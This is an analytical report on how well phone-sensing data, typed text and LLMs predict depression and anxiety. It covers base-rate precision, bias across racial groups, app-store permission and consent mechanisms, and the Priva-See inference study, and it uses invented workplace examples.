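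These results probably wouldn't carry over very far to a stranger, because the models had already seen every student they were tested on. Feng and colleagues used the earliest 70% of each student's samples for training and the last 20% for testing. Each model also did better when given the student's identity, which raised macro-F1 by more than 0.3 for deep learning models, over half of the best score. Some of the models' apparent ability to predict mood from behaviour may therefore come from having learned which students usually score badly.

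None of the fourteen models simply repeats each student's last known level, which would have been a useful baseline. Without examples, the LLMs gave very different answers about the same students. Two sizes of the open model Qwen3 classified every week as normal, a third classified most weeks as moderate, and GPT-4.1 classified nearly all of them as mild. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. When Feng and colleagues supplied a few solved examples that were recent or similar to the case being predicted, all four scores rose to almost exactly the same value, about 0.44. Feng and colleagues conclude that relevant context helps and that larger models don't. But the scores could also be this close because the LLMs were mainly copying the level in the examples, which the missing baseline could have helped to test.

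Deep learning models and LLMs were most accurate with seven days of data, and adding more days didn't help. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that early forecasting works, though it's also consistent with the phone data adding little to the other information the model had about the student. The LLMs did best when 35 daily features were reduced to five broad weekly averages: leisure, time alone, phone time, sleep and social time. A supplier that asks for hourly location may therefore be asking for more detail than it needs.

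### OAK-Mind and the baseline questionnaire

Ji and colleagues' system, OAK-Mind, has an easier task than Feng and colleagues' system because it only has to predict the direction of change since a questionnaire the person filled in at least 50 days earlier.

The system consists of several copies of one LLM, each with its own instructions.

1. Four copies each compare one kind of behaviour (sleep, physical activity, movement between places, or phone use) in the fortnight before the old questionnaire with the same behaviour in a recent fortnight. The LLM receives the figures as plain text, for example a list of 14 daily values for minutes in bed after waking.
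2. Each copy also receives a short summary of published findings. For anxiety, the one on phone use says that more screen time, especially at night, and more frequent unlocking go with higher anxiety.
3. Another copy weighs the four written assessments together, along with the person's old score.
4. A last copy estimates new answers to the questionnaire, and the system compares the total with the old one.

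Ji and colleagues describe a participant whose sleep had got worse while activity and movement had improved. OAK-Mind assessed these signs separately and correctly predicted that the depression score hadn't changed. A version that used a single copy of the LLM for all four kinds of behaviour gave more weight to the bad sleep and wrongly predicted that the person had got worse. The same LLM can evidently produce different reasonable readings of the same fortnight.

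Ji and colleagues compared the system, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with models trained on other participants' data and a rule that always answers "stable". The figures are the share of correct answers.

| Task | People tested | OAK-Mind | Best trained model | Always "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, GLOBEM | 124 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Depression, College Experience | 40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
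| Anxiety, GLOBEM | 124 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Anxiety, College Experience | 40 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

In GLOBEM, OAK-Mind clearly outperformed the trained models at predicting depression. Its leads for anxiety were much smaller. In GLOBEM, it predicted anxiety correctly for about four more people than the rule that uses no data, and in College Experience, its lead over the best trained model was less than one person.

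GPT-5.4's performance depended mostly on its instructions. When Ji and colleagues gave it the GLOBEM data and simply asked for an answer, its results were identical to those of the "stable" rule on every measure. An employee at the supplier who pastes a colleague's sleep log into a chatbot is therefore unlikely to get a useful prediction, though someone who copies the published design might do somewhat better than chance.

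The old questionnaire score may also contribute more to the predictions than it appears to. A person who scored 0 can't improve and a person who scored 6 can't get worse, so the old score already rules out some answers. Ji and colleagues kept the phone data in every variant they tested, so their results don't show how much it adds to the old score alone.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They count a change of one point as a real change, although it may mean nothing clinically. They used only questionnaires that followed 14 complete days of data, which staff who let their batteries run down won't supply. They also didn't check whether the written explanations were accurate. An explanation could correctly report that somebody had been going out less but leave out the reason, such as an injured leg or, in Ben's case, a new baby.

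### Teenagers' typed text

Typed words reveal a person's thoughts far more directly than GPS data does. *Learning Language and Multimodal Privacy-Preserving Markers of Mood from Mobile Data* (2021) used what high-risk teenagers typed, their typing speed and their app use to predict their daily mood. Models of this kind often capture the user's identity as well as their mood, according to the paper's introduction.

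Researchers usually install a special keyboard on participants' phones. *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood* describes one called EARS, which records whatever the participant types in any app, including text messages, social media posts and web searches. It doesn't capture replies or identify the person at the other end. The data were encrypted, and only the study team could read them. The company Ksana Health had no access. The researchers chose these limits, and a commercial keyboard could work without them.

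Funkhouser, Trivedi and colleagues collected about 1.2 million messages from 90 adolescents over 12 months, an average of more than 13,000 each, for their 2023 paper *Detecting adolescent depression through passive monitoring of linguistic markers in smartphone communication*.

In September 2026, a group at Columbia University led by Isaac Treves announced that LLMs had used teenagers' smartphone data to predict the emergence of depressed moods within days, doing better than older algorithms (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Smartphones and Teen Depression*, 2026). The group is now developing an app that would nudge teenagers at risk towards more positive patterns of thought. A press announcement is weak evidence of how well the models predict mood. Before relying on the claim, a school would need to know how many teenagers took part, how often the models raised a false alarm,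 and whether they did better than assuming that tomorrow's mood will match today's.

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), from earlier in the year, gives some reason for caution, although it concerns suicide risk rather than depressed mood. The researchers studied more than 6 million text entries from two groups of 208 and 257 young people. They built a word list of suicide-related teenage language, which found such entries more accurately than LLMs that had seen a few examples. Young people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour used this language more often.

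The main difficulty was interpreting entries in context. Human readers judged 14.5% of the entries to be genuine statements of the writer's own current suicidal thoughts, and 20.2% to be jokes or exaggeration. An LLM asked to pick out the genuine ones reached an F1 of only 0.45. Software can have trouble distinguishing a teenager who types "this homework makes me want to die" from one who needs help that evening.

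### Inference without training data

Until recently, anyone who wanted to infer depression from phone data first had to collect both phone data and questionnaires from a few hundred people. This took money, time and usually ethics committee review. The requirement unintentionally protected privacy by preventing most of those who had only phone data from making such inferences.

LLMs have been reducing the need for labelled data for several years. *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features* (Zhang, Teng and colleagues, 2024) tested them on university students' phone data, and OAK-Mind now matches or beats models trained on hundreds of labelled pairs. The approach doesn't depend on a particular AI company. Ji and colleagues' design outperformed a plain prompt with all four other LLMs they tried, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

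Analyzing text may not even require a paid service. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* tested nine models small enough to run on affordable local hardware and proposed them for large-scale psychological monitoring. A supplier that runs a model on its own machines sends nothing to an AI company, so no outside firm can notice what it is doing or refuse to help.

The app still needs a baseline questionnaire, but that isn't much of an obstacle. Suppose the invented employer's app asks new users the four PHQ-4 questions to "personalise your tips". Carla answers them once, in January. The app can then compare any later fortnight with that first one and estimate whether she is getting worse, without asking her anything again. Ji and colleagues present this as a benefit because it allows estimates between scheduled questionnaires. For Carla, it means the app could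 use those answers to keep generating new statements about her health for as long as it stays on her phone.

A company can use this method and still get poor predictions, and the results above are modest. Without labelled data, it can score every employee within a week but can't tell how many of the scores are false.

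## How often the label is wrong

To test a supplier's accuracy claim, an ethics board needs the classifier's recall, its specificity, and the base rate among the people it will score. Together these give the precision:

Precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

### The Instagram study's own table

Reece and Danforth published these figures for their Instagram classifiers and compared them with the results of general practitioners (GPs) who judged patients without a questionnaire. The GP results come from a pooled analysis by Mitchell and colleagues.

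| | All posts | Posts before diagnosis | GPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.697 | 0.318 | 0.510 |
| Specificity | 0.478 | 0.833 | 0.813 |
| Precision | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.42 |

The all-posts classifier wrongly flags 52% of the healthy user-days. Its balanced accuracy is 0.59, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The pre-diagnosis classifier reaches 0.58, and the GPs reach 0.66.

### The same figures applied to 10,000 staff

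Suppose 8% of the invented employer's 10,000 staff have depression, somewhat more than WHO's worldwide figure of 5.7% for adults. That makes 800 people with depression and 9,200 without.

| | Flagged | Flagged and depressed | Flagged, not depressed | Depressed but missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 5,360 | 558 | 4,802 | 242 | 10% |
| Posts before diagnosis | 1,790 | 254 | 1,536 | 546 | 14% |
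| GPs | 2,128 | 408 | 1,720 | 392 | 19% |

The all-posts classifier flags more than half the workforce. A flagged employee has a 10% chance of being depressed, compared with 5% for an unflagged employee and 8% for the workforce as a whole. The pre-diagnosis classifier's figures are more relevant to an employer, because such an app is sold as a way to find people whom no doctor has seen yet. That classifier misses two thirds of them.

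This calculation is only an illustration because it applies results for user-days to whole people. A real app would have to combine results from a person's many days into one label, and Reece and Danforth didn't test a way to do that. Combining days would help less than it might seem, because days from one person aren't independent evidence.

### Why the published precision looked better

Reece and Danforth report a precision of 60% for this classifier, compared with 10% here, and the difference comes entirely from the base rate. Their recall, specificity and precision imply that about 53% of the observations came from depressed users. In 100 such observations, 53 come from depressed users and the classifier flags 37 of them. It also flags about 25 of the 47 from healthy users, so its precision is 37 ÷ 62, or 60%. More than half of the healthy observations are therefore flagged, although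 Reece and Danforth call this "a relatively low number of false alarms".

The same method gives a base rate of about 21% for the GPs' patients. The published comparison of 60% with 42% therefore sets a classifier working on a half-depressed sample against doctors working on a one-fifth-depressed one. At equal base rates, the doctors come out ahead every time:

| Precision at a base rate of | 53% | 21% | 8% |
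|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 60% | 26% | 10% |
| Posts before diagnosis | 68% | 34% | 14% |
| GPs | 75% | 42% | 19% |

Reece and Danforth call the GP comparison informal and say that comparing such figures isn't statistically robust. They still conclude that their model showed "considerable improvement" over the doctors, and they write that GPs were "more likely than not to misdiagnose healthy subjects as depressed". The second claim confuses the share of positive diagnoses that were wrong, which was most of them, with the share of healthy patients who were misdiagnosed, which was only 19%.

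### A much better classifier

Higher accuracy reduces the share of flags that are false. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies, nearly all of which used wrist-worn devices. The pooled recall for detecting depression was 0.89 and the specificity was 0.93. On the employer's staff, a classifier with these rates would flag 712 people with depression and 644 without, so nearly half of the flags would still be false.

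These figures probably overstate the technology's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 studies used the same public dataset, which covers 55 people, 23 of them depressed. One study drew 2,483 samples from it. Liu and colleagues pooled only internal validation results, meaning tests on data from the same source as the training data, and they name the reliance on public datasets as a limit on how far the results generalise. Finding out how such a system would work on an unfamiliar workforce would require testing it on different people.

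### Movement data from students and from the wider public

The clearest such test for location data is *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran one procedure on two groups of people who had used the same mood-tracking app, MindDoc. They computed 170 features from two weeks of each person's location data and trained models to separate people with at least mild depression from the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person without depression. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

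| Data given to the model | 57 students | 5,262 app users across the US |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Demographics | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Steps | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Everything together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the large group, a model given only facts such as age, gender and education did slightly better than one given two weeks of a person's movement data.

Müller and colleagues trained new models on the larger group from the wider public instead of reusing the student model. These had far more data to learn from but still did little better than chance. The researchers also tried models for narrower groups, such as women aged 16 to 25, in case the mixture of people was hiding a pattern. Those models averaged 0.52, and the best reached only 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved around didn't help either.

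They suggest that students at one university share rules and routines, so a departure from the routine is more informative. They add that location data can't distinguish childcare, remote work or flu from severe depression, which is the problem in Ben's case.

There is also some reason to doubt the 0.82. It comes from 57 students and 170 features, with about 11 people in each test, and the students took part in spring 2020, as the pandemic began. The larger group is not a cross-section of the public either, since everyone in it had chosen to download a mood tracker and 60% were aged 18 to 25. Neither group closely resembles an employer's staff.

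*The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. Location variance and normalised entropy each had a correlation of -0.17 with symptoms, compared with -0.58 in Saeb and colleagues' early study. Time at home had a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in symptoms. The strongest feature, total distance travelled, had a correlation of -0.25. Even these figures may be too high, because Terhorst and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and 15 of the 19 studies were too small to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably. They still think location features could add to a clinical assessment, which is plausible for correlations of this size if a clinician weighs them with other evidence.

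### The same university, a year later

A model can also fail on similar people at a later date. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, ran 18 algorithms on GLOBEM's four yearly student studies. The models predicted whether a student had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, as 47% of the weekly reports showed. The table shows balanced accuracy for the best algorithm in each test and for the algorithm that did best in the first test.

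| Test | Best algorithm | Winner of the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Same students, same year, later weeks | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Train on three years, test on the fourth | 0.547 | 0.502 |
| Train before the pandemic and test after, or the reverse | 0.528 | 0.519 |
| Same students, different year | 0.573 | 0.494 |

The algorithm that performed best within a single year did no better than chance in any other year. One reason is that behaviour changes over time. Daily step counts roughly halved after the lockdown, and a simple program trained on 100 students correctly identified which of the four years a day's data came from 91% of the time. Xu and colleagues say the best algorithm is still far from practical use. Many suppliers report a figure from the first row of this table, which shows only that their model works for people and a period included in its training data.

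### Language markers and race

Text usually predicts depression better than movement data does, but it works much less well for some groups than for others. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half White, matched by age and gender. All filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates. The researchers trained one model on each group's language, using similar amounts of text, then tested both models on both groups. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

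| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' language | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users' language | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Retraining on Black users' own posts didn't solve the problem. Part of the reason is that White users with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, while Black users used these words more overall but at the same rate whether or not they were depressed. Several themes linked to depression in White users, such as self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, were not linked to it in Black users.

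Rai and colleagues offer two explanations. Depression may not show in the language of Black people, or it may show in markers the study didn't measure, such as tone of voice. Two replies dispute the first explanation. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objects that the study doesn't report the sizes of its training and test sets and that it used a standard language model without tuning it to the task. Wang also finds it odd that a model trained on Black users' language did better on White users, since models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are public and that people who face prejudice have good reason to show signs of illness only in private.

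Both objections are reasonable, but they concern the explanation more than the risk. If De Freitas is right, an app that reads public posts will keep missing depressed Black employees because the posts don't contain the information it needs. If Wang is right, a better model might remove the difference in accuracy between groups, and a supplier could show this by publishing its results separately for each group.

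### What the recent reviews add

Reviews of text-based models give higher figures than the tests above. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled accuracy of 0.80. Balanced accuracy was 0.71, but fewer of the studies reported it. Some of that gap may come from comparing different sets of studies, and some may arise because a model can raise its plain accuracy by labelling most people healthy.

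A model's measured accuracy also depends on the quality of the labels. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) left out studies that had identified depressed people by keywords or by their own public statements. The pooled correlation between prediction and label was 0.605 across the 15 remaining models, 0.688 where clinicians had made the diagnosis, and 0.500 where the label came from a self-report scale. A photo or phone app trained on questionnaire labels is closer to the self-report case.

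According to *An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection*, a 2026 review, many social media studies rely on weak labels and very few test their models on independent data. The review also warns that narrow samples may hide differences in performance between demographic groups. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression* rates the certainty of the evidence on undergraduates as very low in every study it covers.

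### Models that know the person

Defenders of these systems can reply that a model should learn what is normal for each person, since people differ. The best evidence for this is the forecasting study by Feng and colleagues, in which giving the best model the student's identity accounted for about half of its macro-F1. The gain was largest for severe weeks, where that model's precision rose from 4% to 92% and its recall from 12% to 49%. A simpler network identified no severe weeks correctly until it was given the student's identity.

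That very large improvement depends on having the person's own history. Each student had contributed at least 61 samples with questionnaire scores. Ji and colleagues also tested an older personalised method, which draws on data from other participants with similar behaviour, on new people. In GLOBEM, it classified the direction of change in depression correctly 32% of the time, while always answering "stable" was correct 45% of the time. Personal patterns also go out of date, as the last row of the GLOBEM table shows for the same students in a different year.

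So the defence holds for someone like a patient in treatment, who agrees to keep answering questionnaires and whose clinician can correct the model. Evidence for that use is also thin. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, a 2025 review, covers nine studies that followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks, only one of which distinguished between worsening, relapse and recovery. The defence doesn't help an employer who wants to score staff who have never filled in a questionnaire, and if the staff did fill one in every week, the employer would hardly need the phone data.

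### Estimates for whole populations

Another reply is that public health officials don't need to be right about any one person. Mayor and Bietti (2023) analysed about 30 million tweets from 1,069 US counties in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*. Counties with more economic hardship used more of the language associated with depression, and this language was related to later health and mental health outcomes. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* (2024) describes the hope that language models could provide early detection of a spike in depression across a population.

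Random errors largely cancel out in a large group. Systematic errors don't, and a small mistake in correcting for them can change the estimate a lot. The all-posts Instagram classifier flags 53.6% of the invented staff, when 8% are depressed. An analyst who knows the exact recall and specificity can work back from 53.6% to 8%, but one who assumes a specificity of 0.50 instead of 0.478 would get 18%.

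Errors are worse when they differ between groups. Mayor and Bietti counted first-person pronouns among their markers of depression, and found more depression language in counties with larger ethnic minority populations. Rai and colleagues found that Black users say "I" more often whether or not they are depressed. Some of the county pattern could therefore reflect how people write rather than how they feel.

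Population estimates are most trustworthy when they track change in one place over time, because a constant bias then matters less, and when they are regularly checked against a survey. They also have to cover large groups, because an average for a county of 50,000 people reveals little about any resident, while an average for a team of six reveals a good deal about each member.

### A flag that only prompts a questionnaire

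The most common reply is that nobody should treat a flag as a diagnosis. In the Medical Xpress press text *AI analysis of social media language predicts depression severity for white Americans* (2024), Rai said that these models can't make diagnoses, but that they show "immense promise" as a screening aid. If they were used only for screening, a mistaken flag would take Ben just a few minutes with a form.

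We can use the invented staff to estimate how much this helps, assuming that the PHQ-9 correctly identifies 85% of people with depression and 85% of those without, as Köse and colleagues report, and that its errors are unrelated to the app's.

| Who fills in the PHQ-9 | Forms | Depressed people found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 10,000 | 680 | 1,380 | 33% |
| Staff flagged by the all-posts classifier | 5,360 | 474 | 720 | 40% |
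| 5,360 staff picked at random | 5,360 | 364 | 740 | 33% |

The app finds 110 more people with depression than picking names at random would. Compared with giving everyone the questionnaire, it saves 4,640 short forms but misses 206 people with depression whom the questionnaire would have caught. It also requires the employer to process the entire staff's photos. The time saved doesn't justify these drawbacks when the form takes a few minutes, though the trade-off would improve with a far better classifier or a much more expensive second step, such as an interview with a clinician.

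For Ben, the reply holds only if the prompt goes to him alone, he can ignore it without consequences, and nobody keeps a list of who received one. If staff know that only flagged people get the questionnaire, anyone who sees the invitation on his screen will conclude that he was flagged.

### Harm from weak and from strong classifiers

Most of the harm from a weak classifier comes from its errors. Among the invented staff, it wrongly flags 4,802 healthy people, and the 242 ill people it misses may be reassured by not being flagged. Müller and colleagues warn that people whom a tool wrongly clears may not seek help, and that people it wrongly flags take up scarce appointments. The errors may also be more common in some groups than in others, as in Rai and colleagues' results.

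A more accurate tool reduces those harms but exposes more people like Anna. With Liu and colleagues' pooled figures, the employer would have a list of 1,356 names, 712 of them people who really are depressed. A manager has little reason to act on a list that is wrong nine times in ten, but would find it much easier to believe one that is right about half the time and comes from a product advertised as 93% specific. The 644 people listed by mistake would then find it harder to persuade anyone that they are well.

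## What people agree to when they grant access

If Anna or Ben complained about their scores, the hypothetical employer could reply that both had tapped "Allow". Legal tests determine whether that counts as consent, but a more basic question is what Anna and Ben could have known when they tapped it.

### The prompt on the phone

Android phones and iPhones isolate each app and block it from reading photos, contacts or location until the user agrees. The operating system displays the request and enforces the answer. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems.

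| | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Refuse, allow once, or allow from now on | Refuse or allow, plus "allow once" for location |
| Reason in the prompt | Not required | Required, in the developer's words |
| Store listing | Developer describes its own data use | Developer describes its own data use |

Android's prompt shows the type of data an app wants but not the reason for the request. Google recommends, but doesn't require, that developers explain the request when an app wants to ask again after a user has refused. Apple rejects apps that give no reason. In a talk for developers, Apple says that people need to know why an app wants access, and how it will use that access, to make an informed decision. But Apple sets few requirements for the content of that reason, and Radway and colleagues find that developers mostly describe the benefits of sharing. The invented app's prompt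 could read "Your location helps us suggest places to unwind", which could be true but would give Ben no reason to expect a depression score.

A user who grants ongoing access also agrees to share data that don't exist yet, such as next month's photos and calendar entries. CommonsWare's *Dangerous Permissions* lists the ways an Android permission can end. The user can turn it off in the settings or grant it only once, and Android can remove it from an app that the user has stopped opening. All of these stop the app from reading more data, but they don't delete what it has already sent to a server.

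Android 17 narrows some of these permissions. Walker's *Contact Picker* (2026) describes a tool that lets users temporarily share selected contacts, with only the details the app needs. According to Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026), Google's store policy will reserve full access to contacts for apps that can't work without it. Android Developers' *Redefining location privacy* describes a new button for sharing location once and a new indicator that appears whenever an app reads the user's location. These changes reduce how much data an app gets, but they don't limit what a company can infer from the data it still receives. An app that monitors sleep and movement can also argue that it needs continuous access.

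### What the app stores can check

Google Play and Apple's App Store both publish a summary of each app's data practices, written by the developer. Google warns developers that its review "is not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of what they declare, because only they know how they handle the data. Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* calls the information "self-reported by the developer". Google may act when it notices that an app behaves differently from its summary, but neither company can see what happens on a supplier's servers. Soon after Apple introduced its labels, a *Washington Post* spot check found misleading labels on more than a dozen apps, according to MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021).

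Even an honest summary can leave out the inference:

- Google doesn't count it as sharing when a developer sends data to a company that processes them on its behalf. The invented supplier could have an AI company analyse Anna's photos and still correctly declare that it shares nothing.
- Google requires developers to declare a location that they have inferred, for example from an internet address. Its definition of health information has no such instruction.
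- Under Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store*, developers must separately consider anything they derive on the phone and send off it. That would cover a depression score calculated on the phone. Apple defines collection as sending data off the device, so a score calculated on the supplier's server seems to fall outside the rule.
- Google exempts private apps from its form, so an employer that distributes an app only to its own staff may not have to publish a summary at all.

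### The Priva-See experiment

Radway and colleagues, mostly from Harvard University, wanted to know what a company could learn from permissions that popular social media apps routinely request. They built an app called Priva-See and recruited 465 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each received $15 for about half an hour.

1. Participants gave the app access to photos, contacts, calendar and current location, and on iPhones to reminders as well.
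2. The app chose ten photos. It favoured screenshots, favourites, albums with names like "private" or "secret", and pictures taken far from home.
3. Two open LLMs from Meta drew conclusions about politics, relationships, health and habits. One read the text and location data, and the other looked at the photos.
4. An LLM picked out the five conclusions most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate.
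5. Participants rated each one for accuracy and comfort, then read the LLM's reasoning and rated that too.

On average, the system needed less than three minutes per person. With five inferences each, participants judged about 2,325 in all.

| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
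| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

About a quarter of the inferences were about location, 17.4% were about money, 8.5% were about medical conditions, and 2.6% (61 inferences) were about mental health. The LLM told one participant that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took the drug Concerta, because their calendar contained the entry "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". It concluded that another was in ongoing psychiatric treatment because of repeated entries for counselling and a psychiatrist. It concluded from a screenshot of a conversation about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that the phone's owner, or someone close to them, had struggled with the condition.

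None of the published examples mentions depression or anxiety. The LLM mostly read what people had written down or saved, whereas the classifiers in earlier sections look for patterns in behaviour. Priva-See is therefore weak evidence that an app could detect depression its user hasn't recorded anywhere. It is much stronger evidence that calendar access can reveal psychiatric care, and many people wouldn't think of that when an app offers to schedule their breathing exercises.

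### How far to trust the accuracy ratings

Only the participants judged accuracy, and some statements were easy to agree with. One of the mental health inferences, based on a history of therapy sessions, was "You prioritize your mental health and well-being". Nearly a quarter of all inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them", so they could be right in more ways than a statement about one person. Radway and colleagues didn't test how many people accept such statements regardless of the evidence, which they could have done by showing participants conclusions drawn from a stranger's phone. They report accuracy by the kind of data behind an inference but not by its subject, so the 48.8% can't be applied to the 61 mental health cases.

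Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study in which data brokers were right about age and gender 24.4% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everyone, while Priva-See could choose its five best guesses about each person.

The ratings could also understate what a company can do. The researchers limited the data and computing time and used off-the-shelf models from 2024, so they call their figures a lower bound on what industry could achieve. That's plausible for a company with someone's entire photo library, though more data would also give it more chances to misread something.

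The participants weren't typical either. About half of the eligible recruits declined, and 28.7% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population. People who will share their photos with researchers for $15 may care less about privacy than those who won't, although the participants' scores on a standard privacy questionnaire were similar to those in earlier studies.

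### Willingness to share afterwards

Before and after the experiment, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app each kind of access. Comfort fell for all four. The published estimates imply that, for a participant with average ratings of the inferences, the odds of choosing a higher comfort level fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for the calendar, 52% for location and 40% for contacts. (The contacts estimate has a margin of error about a fiftieth the size of the others, so something may have gone wrong in that calculation.)

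Radway and colleagues write that comfort fell most when inferences were both accurate and unwelcome. Their estimates clearly support only the link with unwelcome inferences. How accurate people found the inferences made no reliable difference to the change in their comfort for photos, calendar or location.

Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. This is weak evidence that people mind errors more than exposure, because each participant was the first to see the inferences about them, and no managers were involved. When people disliked an accurate inference, the most common reason, given in 65% of cases, was that the subject was sensitive or private.

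At the end of the study, 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they wouldn't. Thirteen people said they would be more willing to share. These are statements of intent, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody checked their phones a month later to see whether they had done what they said.

Radway and colleagues make four recommendations:

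- Permission prompts on every phone should give a reason and a warning. A request for location, for example, should mention that the company can probably work out where the user lives and works.
- The phone should run its own AI model over new data and alert the owner to sensitive items, such as a photo of a medical bill.
- The phone should record which photo or calendar entry an app opened. Apple's current report records only that an app used the photo library.
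- AI companies should ban the use of their models for invasive inferences. Google's policy already requires legally required consent for handling personal data, but an app like Priva-See has the user's consent to read the raw data.

They also suggest letting users preview inferences before granting access, and asking for consent to the inference separately from consent to the data. A separate question would have let Anna refuse the inference. It would still depend on developers disclosing what they infer, which the stores can't check.

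### Five things to know before agreeing

To give informed consent to an inferred label, a person needs to know which data the software uses, what it concludes, who receives that conclusion, how long it is kept, and how to withdraw. Two of the four forms below are real: the permission prompt and the consent procedure that Radway and colleagues used. The other two come from the invented employer and use wording familiar from many apps. Its terms of service read "We use information from your device to personalise and improve our services, and may share it with trusted partners." Its staff email reads "Tick here to join our wellbeing programme. Your manager will never see your individual data."

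| | Terms of service (invented) | Permission prompt | Research consent (Priva-See) | Workplace opt-in (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data | "Information from your device" | Yes, one type at a time | Yes | No |
| Which conclusion | No | No | The kinds of conclusion, with a warning that they may be sensitive or wrong | No |
| Who receives it | "Trusted partners" | No | Authorised researchers only | Not the manager, but nobody else is ruled out |
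| How long | No | Only for one-time access | Until the participant finishes | No |
| How to withdraw | No | Yes, for future data | Instructions for deleting the app, and a choice over sharing each inference | No |

The staff email's promise about managers doesn't cover the personnel department in Anna's case or the promotion panel that considers Carla, though it may make the email look more protective than the prompt. Employees may also find it hard to leave a box unticked when their employer is watching who joins.

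Only the research form covers the conclusion, and it could describe only kinds of conclusion because the researchers didn't know in advance what the LLM would find. One participant wrote afterwards that the conclusions were surprising, though it was easy to see how the software had reached them. Priva-See therefore let participants decide again after seeing each inference whether to share its text with the researchers, write a vaguer summary, or withhold the text. An employer's app could likewise show Anna her score first and send it only if she agrees.

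A limit on how long data can be kept doesn't limit how far back the data go. Reece and Danforth copied participants' Instagram data only once, but the copy covered each person's whole history on the platform. They explained the risk of identification and promised not to publish usernames, but acknowledged that "strict anonymity was nearly impossible to guarantee".

People can also change their minds as their health changes. In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, an interview study, some people with psychosis said that monitoring felt more intrusive and less useful when they were well and following their usual routine than when they were ill and staying at home. A single agreement can't reflect both views, so an app that keeps estimating Carla's mood from her January questionnaire should ask for her consent again at intervals.

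### How many people refuse

Of the 509 people who began Reece and Danforth's survey, 221 (43%) refused to share their Instagram data, despite what the researchers call "numerous privacy guarantees". Other studies found similar or greater reluctance. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* covers two studies that asked people to share existing data in one session with an app designed for mental health screening.

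| Who was asked | What for | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 509 online workers | Instagram history | At most 57% |
| 70 online workers | Text messages | 44% |
| | Calendar | 40% |
| | Location | 20% |
| | Instagram username | 0% |
| 33 students who chose to use an app | Location | 64% |
| | Calendar or contacts | 33% |
| | Call or text records | 30% |

The students had already chosen the smartphone app over a web version, so they were probably more willing than most to grant access. In a wider group of students, 47 had a Twitter account, and 16 of them agreed to share it.

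These rates matter for accuracy as well as for consent. A classifier trained only on people who agreed has no data from those who refused, and nobody knows whether their posts look the same. Given these rates, it would also be unusual for almost an entire workforce to accept. If 95% of the invented employer's staff linked their Instagram accounts, an ethics board should ask whether they understood the request and felt able to refuse it.

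Surveys show that more people approve of a use of personal data in general than accept it for themselves. For *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* (2019), Ford, Curlewis and colleagues asked 183 UK social media users about software that would read Facebook posts and direct people with low mood to charities' services. Among those who answered, 60.0% supported the idea if it worked well, but only 43.9% would agree to it for their own posts, and 15.3% would be comfortable if it happened to them without explicit consent.

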